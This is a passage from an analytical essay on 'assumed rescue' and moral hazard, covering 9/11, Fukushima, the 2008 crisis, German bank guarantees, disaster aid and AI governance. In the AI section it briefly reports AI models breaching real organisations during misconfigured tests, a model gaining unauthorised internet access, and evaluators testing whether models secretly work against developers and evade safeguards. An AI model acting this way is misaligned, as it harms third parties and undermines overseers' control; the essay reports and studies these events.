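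| Did it have the means and the time? | The FBI did not pass on its agent's concern about flying schools; help on the ground was useless against hijackers who meant to die | No: core damage began after 3 hours, and grid power took about 167 | The agencies' models were poor; the government rescued creditors of Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac and Bear Stearns, but not those of Lehman |
| Do documents show that the expectation lowered preparation? | Partly: the plan for crews relied on help on the ground, but the rest comes mainly from later testimony | They show that it lowered the official requirement, which the plant exceeded | Only indirectly, through cheap borrowing and low capital at Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac |
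| Best rival explanation | A belief that hijackers wanted to survive | A belief that a very large tsunami was too unlikely to plan for | A belief that house prices would not fall nationwide |

The evidence on aviation is moderately strong, because the crews' plan directly links the expectation of rescue to the lack of training for a fight. Guideline 27 is very strong evidence that Japanese regulators expected quick repairs, but there is little evidence that it changed anything at Fukushima Daiichi.

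Mortgage finance offers good evidence of moral hazard but weaker evidence of assumed rescue. Lehman's creditors and the investors who trusted ratings wrongly counted on others to rescue them, but there is little record of what they would have done if they had expected no help.

In all three cases, the best rival explanation is that people misjudged the hazard. This mistake also makes them more likely to assume that others will come to the rescue, because a regulator who thinks a long blackout will never happen has little reason to ask how quickly repair crews could restore power.

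Assigning each cause a percentage of the blame would be misleading. Suppose a plant melts down because its owner thought a large flood impossible and expected quick repairs. If correcting either mistake alone would have saved the plant, each accounts for the whole failure, and the shares add up to 200 percent. If saving the plant required correcting both, correcting only one would have achieved nothing, so each share would be zero.

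In three cases, assumed rescue does more to explain why the damage was hard to contain than why the danger arose. At Fukushima Daiichi, planning for a blackout of a few hours would probably have changed little, because the tsunami flooded the batteries too. Flight crews trained to resist might have stopped some of the hijackers, but they would still have faced armed men without warning. If creditors had doubted the government's backing, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac would probably have held more capital and cost taxpayers less, but house prices would still have fallen.

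### Why three disasters cannot settle the cause

People study these cases because they ended badly, and studying only disasters can make a harmless habit look dangerous. Suppose three nuclear plants melt down, and investigators find that all three had relied on outside repairs without checking how long the repairs would take. Both hypothetical industries below are consistent with that finding.

| | Industry A: meltdown | Industry A: no meltdown | Industry B: meltdown | Industry B: no meltdown |
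|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relied on repairs without checking | 3 | 97 | 3 | 97 |
| Did not | 0 | 0 | 0 | 900 |

In industry A, every plant relied on repairs in this way, including the 97 that never melted down. There are no plants without the habit to compare them with, so nobody can tell whether it did any harm. In industry B, only one plant in ten had the habit, yet all three meltdowns happened at those plants. If the habit made no difference, that would happen by chance about one time in 1,000. An investigator who visited only the three ruined plants in either industry would find the habit at all of them.

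Successful rescues are hard to count because they seldom lead to an inquiry, but some are on record. Power soon returned in the few complete blackouts at American nuclear plants before 1988, many hijackings ended peacefully on the ground, and regulators protected every creditor of Continental Illinois in 1984. Institutions were relying on others in these cases too, and the help came. Cases in which an institution expected no help and failed anyway would also make reliance look less important.

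Knowing the outcome also changes how people judge earlier decisions. Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski tested this in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995) by asking people about a city that could pay for a precaution against flooding. Most people who were given only what the city knew beforehand thought a flood was too unlikely to justify the cost, but most of those who were told that the flood had happened thought the city was negligent for reaching the same conclusion.

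Official inquiries face this problem on a much larger scale. After an attack, investigators can pick out the one memo about flying schools, but officials had to notice it among many other warnings. The FAA's intelligence staff alone selected at least 36,500 classified reports a year for closer reading. Hindsight makes it easy to exaggerate how obvious it was that a rescuer would fail, but it cannot have influenced the wording of Guideline 27, which predates the accident.

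### German banks that lost a guarantee

A better test is possible when some institutions lose a rescuer and similar ones do not. German governments used to guarantee the debts of the country's public savings banks, which lend to households and local firms. Private banks complained that this was unfair competition, and on 17 July 2001 Germany agreed under European pressure to abolish the guarantee. No banking crisis had prompted the change, so a crisis is less likely to explain any effects that followed.

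In theory, losing their guarantee could have made the savings banks either more careful or more reckless. Without a guarantee, creditors should press a bank to be more careful. But a guarantee also lets a bank borrow cheaply, which raises the value of its future profits (its franchise value) and gives it more to lose if it fails. A bank that loses this advantage has less to protect and may take more risks.

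Gropp, Gruendl and Guettler (2010), in *The Impact of Public Guarantees on Bank Risk Taking*, studied 452 savings banks and 87,702 of their business borrowers from 1996 to 2006. They scored each borrower on a weighted sum of five financial ratios, such as profits relative to assets, with higher scores for safer firms. After adjusting for local conditions, they found that the average score rose by 7.5 percent once the banks lost their public guarantee. The average loan shrank by about €100,000, or 17.2 percent, and the interest rate margin rose by 0.46 percentage points even though the borrowers were safer.

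Borrowers' average score rose by 0.29 at the banks that had riskier borrowers before 2001, compared with 0.08 at the safer banks. The researchers took this as a sign that the guarantee had mattered most to the banks that took the most risk. However, a group selected for unusually low scores will often move back towards the average anyway.

Every German bank might have become more cautious after 2001, so Gropp and colleagues also compared the savings banks with 877 banks that the change did not affect. They had no data on those banks' borrowers and used a measure of each bank's own safety instead:

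safety = (average return on assets + capital ratio) ÷ standard deviation of the return on assets.

This is roughly how many standard deviations returns would have to fall to wipe out the bank's capital. The table gives averages of the natural logarithm of this number.

| | 1995–2000 | 2001–2006 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savings banks | 3.18 | 3.68 | +0.50 |
| Other banks | 4.26 | 3.62 | −0.64 |

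Subtracting one change from the other gives an effect of 1.14 in favour of the savings banks. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount if the guarantee had stayed. More than half of the 1.14 comes from the other banks becoming riskier. Germany's recession in 2002 and 2003 could have produced part of the gap if it hit the other banks harder. The researchers could not formally test whether the two groups had followed the same trend on this measure before 2001.

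They attributed the savings banks' caution partly to pressure from creditors. The extra interest that investors demanded on savings banks' bonds rose from 0.45 to 0.51 percentage points around the announcement, but barely changed for other banks. However, bonds issued before the decision kept their guarantee, so it is unclear why investors would have thought them riskier. Banks could also issue guaranteed bonds until July 2005, provided these matured by the end of 2015.

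Körner and Schnabel (2013), in *Abolishing Public Guarantees in the Absence of Market Discipline*, studied the same event and found the opposite, that savings banks took more risk after losing the guarantee. In their account, borrowing became more expensive because of trouble at the Landesbanken, the larger regional banks in the same public network, and not because creditors were watching the savings banks more closely. The higher costs reduced the savings banks' franchise value and led them to gamble. Savings banks get most of their money from depositors, whom deposit insurance protected throughout, which supports this view.

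The Landesbanken themselves also took more risk. Fischer, Hainz and colleagues (2014), in *Government Guarantees and Bank Risk Taking Incentives*, analysed 1,578 loans to German companies, most of them made jointly by several banks. Before July 2001, companies that borrowed from Landesbanken were about as risky as other banks' borrowers. Afterwards, the average score of the Landesbanken's borrowers fell by 0.52 relative to the others (lower scores again mean more risk). The Landesbanken did not charge these borrowers more, although other banks were raising their rates. The shift was greater at the Landesbanken that expected the largest cuts in their credit ratings.

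Fischer and colleagues blamed the four-year transition. The Landesbanken knew they would soon lose their cheap funding, but until then they could still borrow with a guarantee, so creditors had little reason to restrain them. The banks sold large amounts of guaranteed bonds during those years. They also sponsored investment vehicles that bought mortgage-backed securities, and by 2006 seven Landesbanken accounted for 8.4 percent of the world market in the short-term debt that funded such vehicles. The researchers said that a weaker implicit guarantee remained even after 2005.

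A guarantee can also affect firms that do not have one. Hakenes and Schnabel (2006), in *The impact of state guarantees on banks' risk-taking*, found that protected banks did not take higher risks but their competitors did. If that is right, comparing savings banks with their rivals can mislead, because the rivals were also responding to the guarantee.

These German results show that an institution may become more careful or less careful after losing a rescuer. All the studies measure moral hazard, because the guarantee was real before 2001 and the banks' creditors had read the law correctly. An institution that relies on a rescuer without ever checking whether help would come may change its behaviour only after that help fails to arrive.

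### Disaster aid and flood insurance

Households that receive disaster aid can learn how much help the government actually gives. *Does federal disaster assistance crowd out flood insurance?* (Kousky, Michel-Kerjan and Raschky, 2018) used American data from 2000 to 2011 to test how this affects the insurance they buy. Simply comparing aid with insurance across places would be misleading, because FEMA does not pay for losses that insurance covers, so places with more insurance receive less aid even if aid has no effect on how much insurance people buy.

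Kousky, Michel-Kerjan and Raschky's earlier study of Florida, *Does Federal Disaster Assistance Crowd Out Private Demand for Insurance?* (2013), dealt with this by using political influences on aid, much as Landry and colleagues did. Politically important places tend to get more aid in election years, and the researchers assumed that elections affect insurance purchases only through aid.

In the later, national study, grants to households reduced the average flood cover bought the following year by $4,000 to $5,000, or about 3 percent. The average grant after a flood was $2,984, so cover fell by more than people had received. The practical effect was still small. These figures imply average cover of roughly $150,000, and a household that cut that by 3 percent would lose out only if a flood did more than $145,500 of damage.

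The grants did not change how many people had insurance, probably because the law requires recipients to buy a policy. Cheap government loans had no systematic effect on insurance purchases. Kousky and colleagues cautioned that larger grants might have different effects, and that nobody knows what recipients would do without the requirement.

The Florida results bear more directly on assumed rescue. In the quarter of postcode areas with the largest average grants, a further $1,000 of aid reduced average cover by nearly $18,700. In the quarter with the smallest grants, it increased cover by more than $20,500. The researchers suggested that people who received a lot concluded that aid could replace insurance, while people who received little realised that it could not. If so, the second group had expected too much from aid and bought more insurance once they saw how little it provided. They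 had good reason to buy more, because in 2012 federal rules capped a household's grant at $31,900, and a typical grant for home repairs was about $4,000.

Other American data suggest the opposite. *Role of Post-Disaster Federal Payouts on Flood Insurance in the US* reports that counties had 5.2 percent more flood policies and 4.6 percent more total coverage in the year after a federal payout. The legal requirement to buy insurance could explain some of this increase. In Florida, aid also slightly increased the number of policies, but the effect disappeared when Kousky and colleagues left out the compulsory ones. A recent flood may also frighten people into buying insurance whether or not they receive aid.

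Researchers can avoid much of this difficulty by choosing at random who gets help. Roeckert, Mogge and colleagues (2026) used such an experiment from western Mongolia, where some herding households received cash during the extreme winter of 2020–21, before its full effects had reached them. They then checked insurance records to see whether these households were less likely to insure their livestock, and found only a small effect that they could not distinguish from zero. Still, a single payment may not have led herders to expect another.

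These studies measure what people did after receiving aid, whereas assumed rescue concerns what they expect beforehand. Landry and colleagues measured expectations in their Gulf Coast survey and estimated a much larger effect. Expecting aid may matter more than having received it, but the difference could also come from the different statistical methods or from excluding recipients whom the law already required to buy insurance.

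National governments resemble the institutions in the three cases more closely than households do. The Cato Institute, an American think tank that favours limited government, cites research by Paul Raschky and Manijeh Schwindt on 5,089 natural disasters in 81 developing countries between 1979 and 2012. They found that past foreign aid weakened recipients' incentives to protect themselves. This supports the assumed-rescue explanation, but countries that receive a lot of aid may also be poorer or worse governed in ways that statistics do not fully capture.

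A promise of rescue can also encourage some kinds of preparation. After the attacks of 2001, the American government agreed to share insurers' losses from terrorism. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) cites evidence that this led insurers to take more risk than insurers under similar schemes in other rich countries. But it also argues that this programme and the early government guarantee for nuclear operators led more firms to buy private insurance. The government covered only the part of the risk that private insurers would not accept, so a private market could develop for the rest.

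Protection may be worth providing even where it creates moral hazard. Gruber and Solomon (2026), in *Optimal Flood Insurance in a Second-Best World*, estimated that the benefits of subsidising American flood insurance significantly outweighed the cost of moral hazard. These benefits included protecting households from jumps in their premiums when their estimated risk changed. They put the best subsidy at 52 percent of the premium, close to what the government had paid before a recent reform.

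Most of the effects of aid on insurance are modest, uncertain or absent, and none of the studies involves an institution facing a catastrophe it has never experienced. A nuclear regulator may never see a meltdown, so it may lack the kind of evidence that people in flood zones get from their neighbours' claims. This could make the effect of assumed rescue larger in the three cases than in the studies, but nobody has measured whether it does.

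### Broader theories of disaster

Several well-known theories explain organisational failures without reference to rescuers. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some technologies will have serious accidents however carefully people run them. These systems are complex, so small faults combine in ways nobody foresees. They are also tightly coupled, so one failure quickly leads to the next and operators have little time to step in.

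If Perrow is right about a system, checking whether the assumed rescuer could help would not prevent the accident, because nobody could have predicted what to prepare for. His theory is therefore a rival explanation to assumed rescue. But tight coupling also makes relying on help more dangerous, because help has less time to arrive. At Fukushima Daiichi, explosions and radiation repeatedly drove away the crews trying to restore power. Regulators who had thought about such interactions would have had more reason to doubt that repairs would go smoothly.

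The theory fits the other two cases less well. The hijackings were deliberate attacks, and Perrow himself denied that the financial crisis was a normal accident. In *The Meltdown Was Not an Accident* (2010), he blamed financiers and politicians for knowingly pursuing their own interests, and argued that complexity had mainly helped them deceive others.

Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) develops the theory of the normalisation of deviance, in which organisations gradually come to accept warning signs. Engineers first found damage to a booster rocket's O-rings in 1981, but the shuttle came back safely. They found more damage after later flights, and each safe return made the damage seem more acceptable. Similarly, a bank might relax its lending rules slightly each year because the previous year's loans had performed well.

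This can happen even if nobody expects to be rescued, because people may conclude that the danger is small. But a backup can speed it up. Shuttle engineers accepted damage to the first O-ring partly because a second one sat behind it. NASA had formally stopped counting the second ring as a reliable backup in December 1982, yet managers were still relying on it the night before the launch in 1986.

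The expectation of a bailout may work similarly. INSEAD Knowledge describes a simulation in which organisations took more risks each time a risk did no harm. When they were also too big to fail, disasters became more frequent and more severe. The researchers noted that earlier studies had not found that being too big to fail always causes harm. Their result also comes from a model rather than from real firms.

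The timing of a decline in preparation could help distinguish the two explanations. If deviance is becoming normal, preparation should weaken a little after each close call that ends well. If an institution is assuming rescue, preparation should drop when a rescuer appears and recover when people learn that the rescuer has gone. Close calls that end well because someone stepped in are harder to interpret, since they make the hazard seem less dangerous and rescue seem more reliable.

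Voters may also give governments a reason to prepare too little. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared American election results with federal spending on disasters. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief spending but not for spending on preparedness, even though the researchers estimated that a dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 of future damage. Brookings found that the federal government provides seven times as much funding for recovery from disasters as for resilience to them, although it did not test how this imbalance affects behaviour.

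A president who neglects preparedness for this reason is not assuming rescue. He may know that nobody will help the federal government, but expect voters to care more about relief. That same voter preference makes federal relief more likely, which gives a town council a reason to count on it. The council may also expect no reward from its own voters for buying pumps. If the town floods without pumps, it is hard to tell which reason mattered more, because either would have produced the same budget.

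## Who in AI expects whom to prevent or repair a failure

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a few other companies are trying to build artificial intelligence (AI) that outperforms people at most intellectual work, known as superintelligence. Several people leading this work think it could end in catastrophe, for example if someone used a system to make a biological weapon, or if a system acted against its developers' wishes and nobody could stop it. No such catastrophe has happened, so there is no official inquiry to consult. The evidence about who expects whom to prevent one comes from public remarks, laws, and companies' policies and behavior.

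Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want to halt the development of superintelligence, make the most direct claim that people in AI expect others to rescue them. In "Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?", a page on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they say they often meet policymakers in Washington who think the AI companies have their systems under control. But people in the industry regularly tell them that regulation will fix the problem. They conclude that nearly everyone in power imagines that "somebody else is going to solve the issue".

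This is an impression from private meetings, and Yudkowsky and Soares do not name or count the policymakers. They also infer part of it from politicians often saying that America must win the AI race, since they argue that nobody can win a race to superintelligence unless someone first solves the technical problem of controlling it. But they concede that some politicians may only have better chatbots in mind. An adviser they know described Congress in June 2025 as generally not believing the companies that said they were working on superintelligence. A politician who doubts that superintelligence is coming thinks the hazard is unlikely and isn't waiting for anyone to deal with it. The claim is therefore some evidence that policymakers expect someone to solve the control problem, but not that they prepare less as a result.

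Experts also divide the responsibility between the same two groups. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 risks over three rounds, showing them one another's reasons between rounds. The experts thought AI users and the public were the most vulnerable, and gave the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. They also estimated a 16.6 percent chance that competition between developers would lead to a catastrophe (for example, more than a million deaths) within five years. These ratings concern who ought to act. Two groups that share a duty can each leave it to the other, as bystanders do, but the study doesn't show that either group expects the other to act or prepares less as a result.

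### Sundar Pichai's faith in humanity

Yudkowsky and Soares's main example from industry is a remark that Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, made in an interview with Lex Fridman, which PPC Land (2025) dates to 5 June 2025. Fridman put the chance that AI would destroy human civilisation at about 10 percent and asked Pichai for his own figure (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Sundar Pichai*).

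Pichai didn't give one. He said he had always felt people must think actively about the risks and work very hard to make the technology turn out well. A company can achieve almost anything if all its staff want the same thing, he said, but humanity is very hard to organise that way. If the chance of doom were really high, however, all of humanity would at some point want to prevent it and make more progress. He called this a "self-modulating aspect" of the problem. He thought "the underlying risk is actually pretty high", but was optimistic because he had faith that people would rise to the occasion.

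Yudkowsky and Soares summarise Pichai's optimism fairly, though they omit his remark about working hard. Pichai clearly expected help from humanity in general, which has no agreement or plan to provide it. But nothing in the interview suggests that Google did less safety work because of this expectation. In 2023 he had told other interviewers that he saw no effective way to pause AI development without involving governments, which is a reason for one company to think it cannot solve the problem alone.

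A danger corrects itself only if it alarms people early enough for them to act. Suppose a hazard doubles every four months, and a government needs two years after the first alarm to pass and enforce a law. By then the hazard has doubled six times and is 64 times as large. If the government needs only six months, the hazard is less than three times as large. Pichai did not discuss how long the response might take.

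### The case for expecting society to respond

Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in the field, argued in late 2023 that it was reasonable to rely to some extent on society to respond to AI's dangers. He objected to scenarios in which AI becomes steadily more dangerous while the public and governments barely react. Over the previous year, President Biden had signed an executive order on AI safety, Britain had hosted an international summit, Congress had held hearings, and leading scientists had warned publicly of extinction. Barnett thought that people who reacted this strongly when AI had done little harm would do more as its effects grew.

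Barnett's argument depends on AI improving continuously and noticeably over years, which would give people time to study failures while they were still small. Yudkowsky had argued in 2017 that no event would ever make it common knowledge that the time to act had come. He also pictured a small team whose AI would become far more capable within weeks or hours. Barnett replied that this now looked very unlikely, because companies were selling AI to the public at every stage of its development.

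Barnett gave a probability of 60 to 90 percent that before 2035 the United States would require sensible tests for deception in the most powerful models. He advised people worried about AI to spend less effort on getting regulation passed and more on making it good, because legislators often write poor rules for technology they don't understand. He also named a problem that society might not solve by itself, the gradual drift of future AI systems' values away from human ones.

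Barnett expected governments to come to the rescue, so he recommended less preparation of one kind. He had also considered whether they would be willing to act, and gave reasons for thinking they would. This is closer to a sound division of labour than to assumed rescue, provided that governments act in time and know what to do.

Events since then support part of his case. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. But in the summer of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests, and by the end of September the White House had negotiated a safety agreement with six companies. Visible harm did bring a quick response, though a voluntary one. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is less confident that governments will act quickly. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared political institutions to Treebeard,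 the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello. In four years, he wrote, AI models had gone from barely managing a line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

### What companies promise if their rivals do less

The large developers publish frameworks that set out the safeguards they will use as their models become more capable, and several include an exception for competition. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risk had changed, announce the decision and judge that relaxing the requirements would not meaningfully add to the overall danger. Google DeepMind wrote in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other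 companies adopted similar ones.

Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026, it dropped that pledge and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

These clauses let a company prepare less because it fears that nobody else will be careful, not because it expects rescue. If nobody else is careful, its own restraint would lose it customers without making the world safer. The men who shouted less in groups may have reasoned the same way, if they expected their partners to slack. Amodei argues similarly for continuing to build AI at all. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes him rejecting a full pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

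### What the laws leave to developers

California's law on the most capable AI models took effect in January 2026. The largest developers must publish a safety framework and report critical incidents to the state's emergency office, usually within 15 days. Legislators removed an earlier requirement for outside audits. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Both states let developers design their own safety tests and rely on publicity, reporting and fines to hold them accountable.

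The European Union's AI Act requires the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. The European Commission can also test these models itself and restrict their sale. The Act places other duties on companies that build products from these models.

In all three places, lawmakers expect developers to find most faults. The laws added duties where few or none had existed, so this expectation does not show that preparation fell. California might be an exception if legislators dropped audits because they thought developers' own tests were good enough, but they could also have wanted to limit costs or win the industry's support.

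A law can cause one company to rely on another. Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, an article by one of the researchers involved, describes a mathematical model of two firms. One makes a general-purpose AI model, and the other turns it into a product, such as software that summarises doctors' notes. Each decides how much to spend on safety and performance. The researchers found that setting a minimum safety level for the second firm alone could leave the product less safe than no rule at all, if that minimum was no higher than the level the firms would have reached anyway.

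A simplified example with invented numbers shows how such a rule can make a difference. Each pair lists the model maker's profit first and the medical firm's second, in millions of dollars.

| | Medical firm tests | Medical firm does not test |
|---|---|---|
| Model maker invests in safety | 25, 35 | 0, 30 |
| Model maker does not invest | 28, 8 | 10, 10 |

The model maker decides first. Without a rule, it knows that if it invests, the medical firm will test the product, because the medical firm earns 35 by testing and 30 by not testing. If the model maker doesn't invest, the medical firm won't test, because it would earn 8 by testing and 10 by not testing. The model maker therefore earns 25 by investing and 10 by not investing, so it invests and the medical firm tests.

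If a law requires the medical firm to continue the testing it already does, there is no longer a threat that it will stop. The model maker then earns 28 by not investing and 25 by investing, so it stops investing, and the product loses half its protection. A rule that covers both firms prevents this. In some versions of the researchers' own model, such a rule made the product better and safer and left both firms richer.

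The model maker in this example correctly predicts that the medical firm will obey the law, so the model maker's behaviour is moral hazard. It would be assuming rescue if it also took for granted that the medical firm could find faults inside the general-purpose model. Such faults are hard for that firm to identify, according to the article. The article's theoretical model describes an incentive and includes no measurements of real companies' behaviour, so it is not evidence that developers have cut their safety work.

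### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83* that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The signatories declared that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely" (The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026).

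They agreed to four layers of checks. Each company will monitor its models for dangerous abilities and for unintended access to other systems. An internal team will confirm that the monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator will assess it independently. A committee of the company's board will receive reports from all of them and make sure that someone fixes any problems.

The companies thus run or hire every layer. Business Standard's *US AI accord* says the accord creates no common government-appointed auditor and prescribes no single way of testing. The companies will meet to agree on standards among themselves. The government had left a similar gap in 2023, when seven companies made voluntary commitments to President Biden. Some of the commitments called for outside oversight, but Fortune (2023) noted that they did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies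 accountable.

The accord is good evidence that the federal government expects the major AI developers to regulate themselves. Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the country would stick to self-regulation for these companies. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised working with them instead of regulating them.

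It is harder to say whether this expectation made the government prepare less. In *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring notes that in June the president had ordered a voluntary system for officials to examine the most capable models before release. The firm thought the accord went in the opposite direction. But an administration that dislikes regulation might have chosen a light approach even if it had little faith in the companies. In October the president also created a federal task force to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, and the signatories acknowledged that it might make sense to turn their promises into law.

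Officials have also started to follow up. On 3 December they met the companies and agreed dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each company is to form its internal team and hire an auditor by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum standards for its controls, and its board committee will aim to have met. If officials ask for proof, they will be able to check whether the companies they rely on to prevent or repair a failure have hired auditors, though it will take longer to learn whether the auditors do good work.

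The layers of oversight could also weaken one another. A board committee that sees a clean report from the auditor may ask the internal team fewer questions, and an auditor who depends on a company's data may miss whatever the company missed. Rating agencies had the same weakness before 2008. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, called the lack of control over auditors a giant loophole, though her firm sells AI audits and would probably benefit from stricter rules on who may do them.

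### Who was supposed to check the tests

Developers test whether their models can carry out cyberattacks, ideally in an environment that isn't connected to real targets. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

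Outside contractors had helped to run the tests. In such an arrangement, either side could assume the other had confirmed that the environment was closed. The contractor might expect the developer to know its own model and insist on suitable precautions, while the developer might expect a specialist firm to check the connections before starting a test.

A misconfigured test does not prove that either party relied on the other to check it. Both may have checked and missed the same mistake, or their contract may have assigned the check to neither. The incidents alone show only that checking failed. To establish assumed rescue, an investigator would need a record of someone skipping a check because the other party was supposed to have done it. Under the accord's wording, each company answers for its own technology, so the developer would be responsible for the set-up whoever ran the test. The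 developer could not then blame the party that ran it, but the wording doesn't determine who checks the connections on the day.

OpenAI's models breached the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July, and California later sued. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general listed about 80 incidents and blamed a culture that put growth and speed ahead of safety. If he is right, OpenAI was rushing and was not necessarily relying on anyone else to prevent or repair a failure.

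### Who would bear the loss

By November 2025 OpenAI had committed to spend about $1.4 trillion on computing over eight years, with annualized revenue of roughly $20 billion. Its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told a *Wall Street Journal* conference that month that a government backstop, or guarantee, could make it cheaper to borrow for chips. Critics accused the company of asking for a bailout in advance. Friar wrote the same day that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop and that she had chosen the wrong word.

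David Sacks, who advised the White House on AI, said that there would be no federal bailout for AI. He argued that if one developer failed, others would take its place. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres, and that it had discussed loan guarantees only for chip factories in the United States.

An explicit guarantee would have been a known promise, so any extra borrowing it encouraged would have been moral hazard. Altman came closer to assumed rescue in an interview with the economist Tyler Cowen released that week, when he said he expected the government to end up as AI's insurer of last resort because it already plays that role for anything large enough. He did not expect it to write insurance policies for AI the way it does for nuclear power. The remark shows whom Altman expected to bear a very large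 loss, but not that OpenAI borrowed more or spent less on safety as a result.

The Samaritan's dilemma makes Sacks's promise hard to believe. His argument about competitors makes it more believable if one developer fails alone, but helps less if they all fail together, as in Farhi and Tirole's model.

Several legal proposals are meant to make developers bear more of the loss. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposed in 2024 that courts award extra damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been catastrophes. He reasoned that nobody can collect damages after a disaster that bankrupts the developer or destroys the courts, so courts must make developers pay for the risk earlier.

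Suppose a type of system has a 1 in 100 chance each year of an accident that costs $10 million, and a 1 in 100,000 chance of a disaster that costs $1 trillion. The expected cost of the disaster is $10 million a year. If the developer will never pay for the disaster, a court could recover that expected cost by adding $10 million ÷ 0.01, or $1 billion, to the damages for the smaller accident. A developer that expected to pay this would have a reason to prevent both. But a court would have to estimate the probability of something that has never happened, and a small developer might not have $1 billion. Weil therefore also suggested compulsory insurance.

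Insurers may not want to cover AI risks. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that several had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. Cristian Trout has proposed that the government insure the largest AI risks and charge each developer a fee based on how dangerous its systems are. This would replace a vague expectation of public help with a contract that has a price. The European Commission withdrew a proposed directive on AI liability in 2025. These proposals are attempts to change what developers expect, so they are not evidence that developers expect to be rescued or prepare less as a result.

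### Companies that held back

OpenAI slowed its own work twice in 2026 because of safety problems. In September it delayed training its most powerful models after an internal model gained unauthorised access to the internet. It also shelved the public release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because of internal safety tests, according to Reuters. A developer that was leaving safety to others would have little reason to accept such delays at its own expense. In both cases, though, OpenAI was dealing with a failure it already faced.

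Anthropic's delay is stronger evidence, because Amodei said that no incident had caused it. In *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, Lotz (2026) reported on 30 November that the company had put off pre-training its next model until at least January. Pre-training is the first and most expensive stage of building a model. Anthropic would also wait 14 days after training any model that advanced the state of the art before using it to research improvements to later models. The purpose is to keep people involved as AI takes over more of the work of building AI. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models, and Amodei wrote of "costly delays".

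UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from improving models to safety, security and monitoring, and that more than 100 other employees were to follow. Smaller research projects continued. These moves increased the company's preparation, and they came soon after it went public and gained investors who might object.

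Amodei suggested a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days, at least four times as long as Anthropic's own. Competition can easily explain the gap without any belief that someone else will prevent the disaster, since a long wait puts a company at less of a disadvantage if its rivals must wait too. Critics think that even the voluntary steps achieve little while the race goes on. thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that when Anthropic builds superintelligence to set a good example, it encourages others to build it too.

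OpenAI has also signed agreements with four outside organisations, which ITPro reports will have access to material such as unreleased models and training data. Apollo Research will look for signs that models could secretly work against their developers and test whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will assess alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend) and monitoring during OpenAI's largest run of one kind of training. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training.

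Embedded evaluators are a check on the company, but its staff could also come to rely on them as another safeguard. OpenAI hopes they will find failures it had not anticipated. This is a reasonable expectation and does not show that its own researchers have become less careful. Publishing which failures OpenAI found and which the evaluators found might help keep those researchers careful, as individual feedback did for participants in Cymek's monitoring experiment.

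The companies' calls for binding rules could mean that they are relying on government to prevent a failure, or that they know they cannot yet rely on it. Amodei wants developers to assess risks before they train a model or use it internally, and he wants government or licensed outside testers to examine models, with power to block dangerous ones. He thinks only a law can make every company comply. Yudkowsky and Soares might see him as another person from industry saying that regulation will fix the problem. But someone who campaigns for regulation evidently knows that it does not yet exist, and Anthropic took some of these steps before any law required them. Anthropic, at least, wants outside help but has not prepared less because of it. When a company asks for rules and changes nothing in the meantime, its calls are weaker evidence that it is not counting on rescue.

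Some policymakers don't think the companies have AI under control. Dave Karpf, a critic of the industry, asked in September whether it should be allowed to police itself at all (Karpf 2026, in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*). Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, answered Amodei's November essay with "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better." Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI. Their bill is evidence against the broad version of Yudkowsky and Soares's claim, though the views of two legislators don't show what most of Congress believes.

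## What the three cases can and cannot show about AI governance

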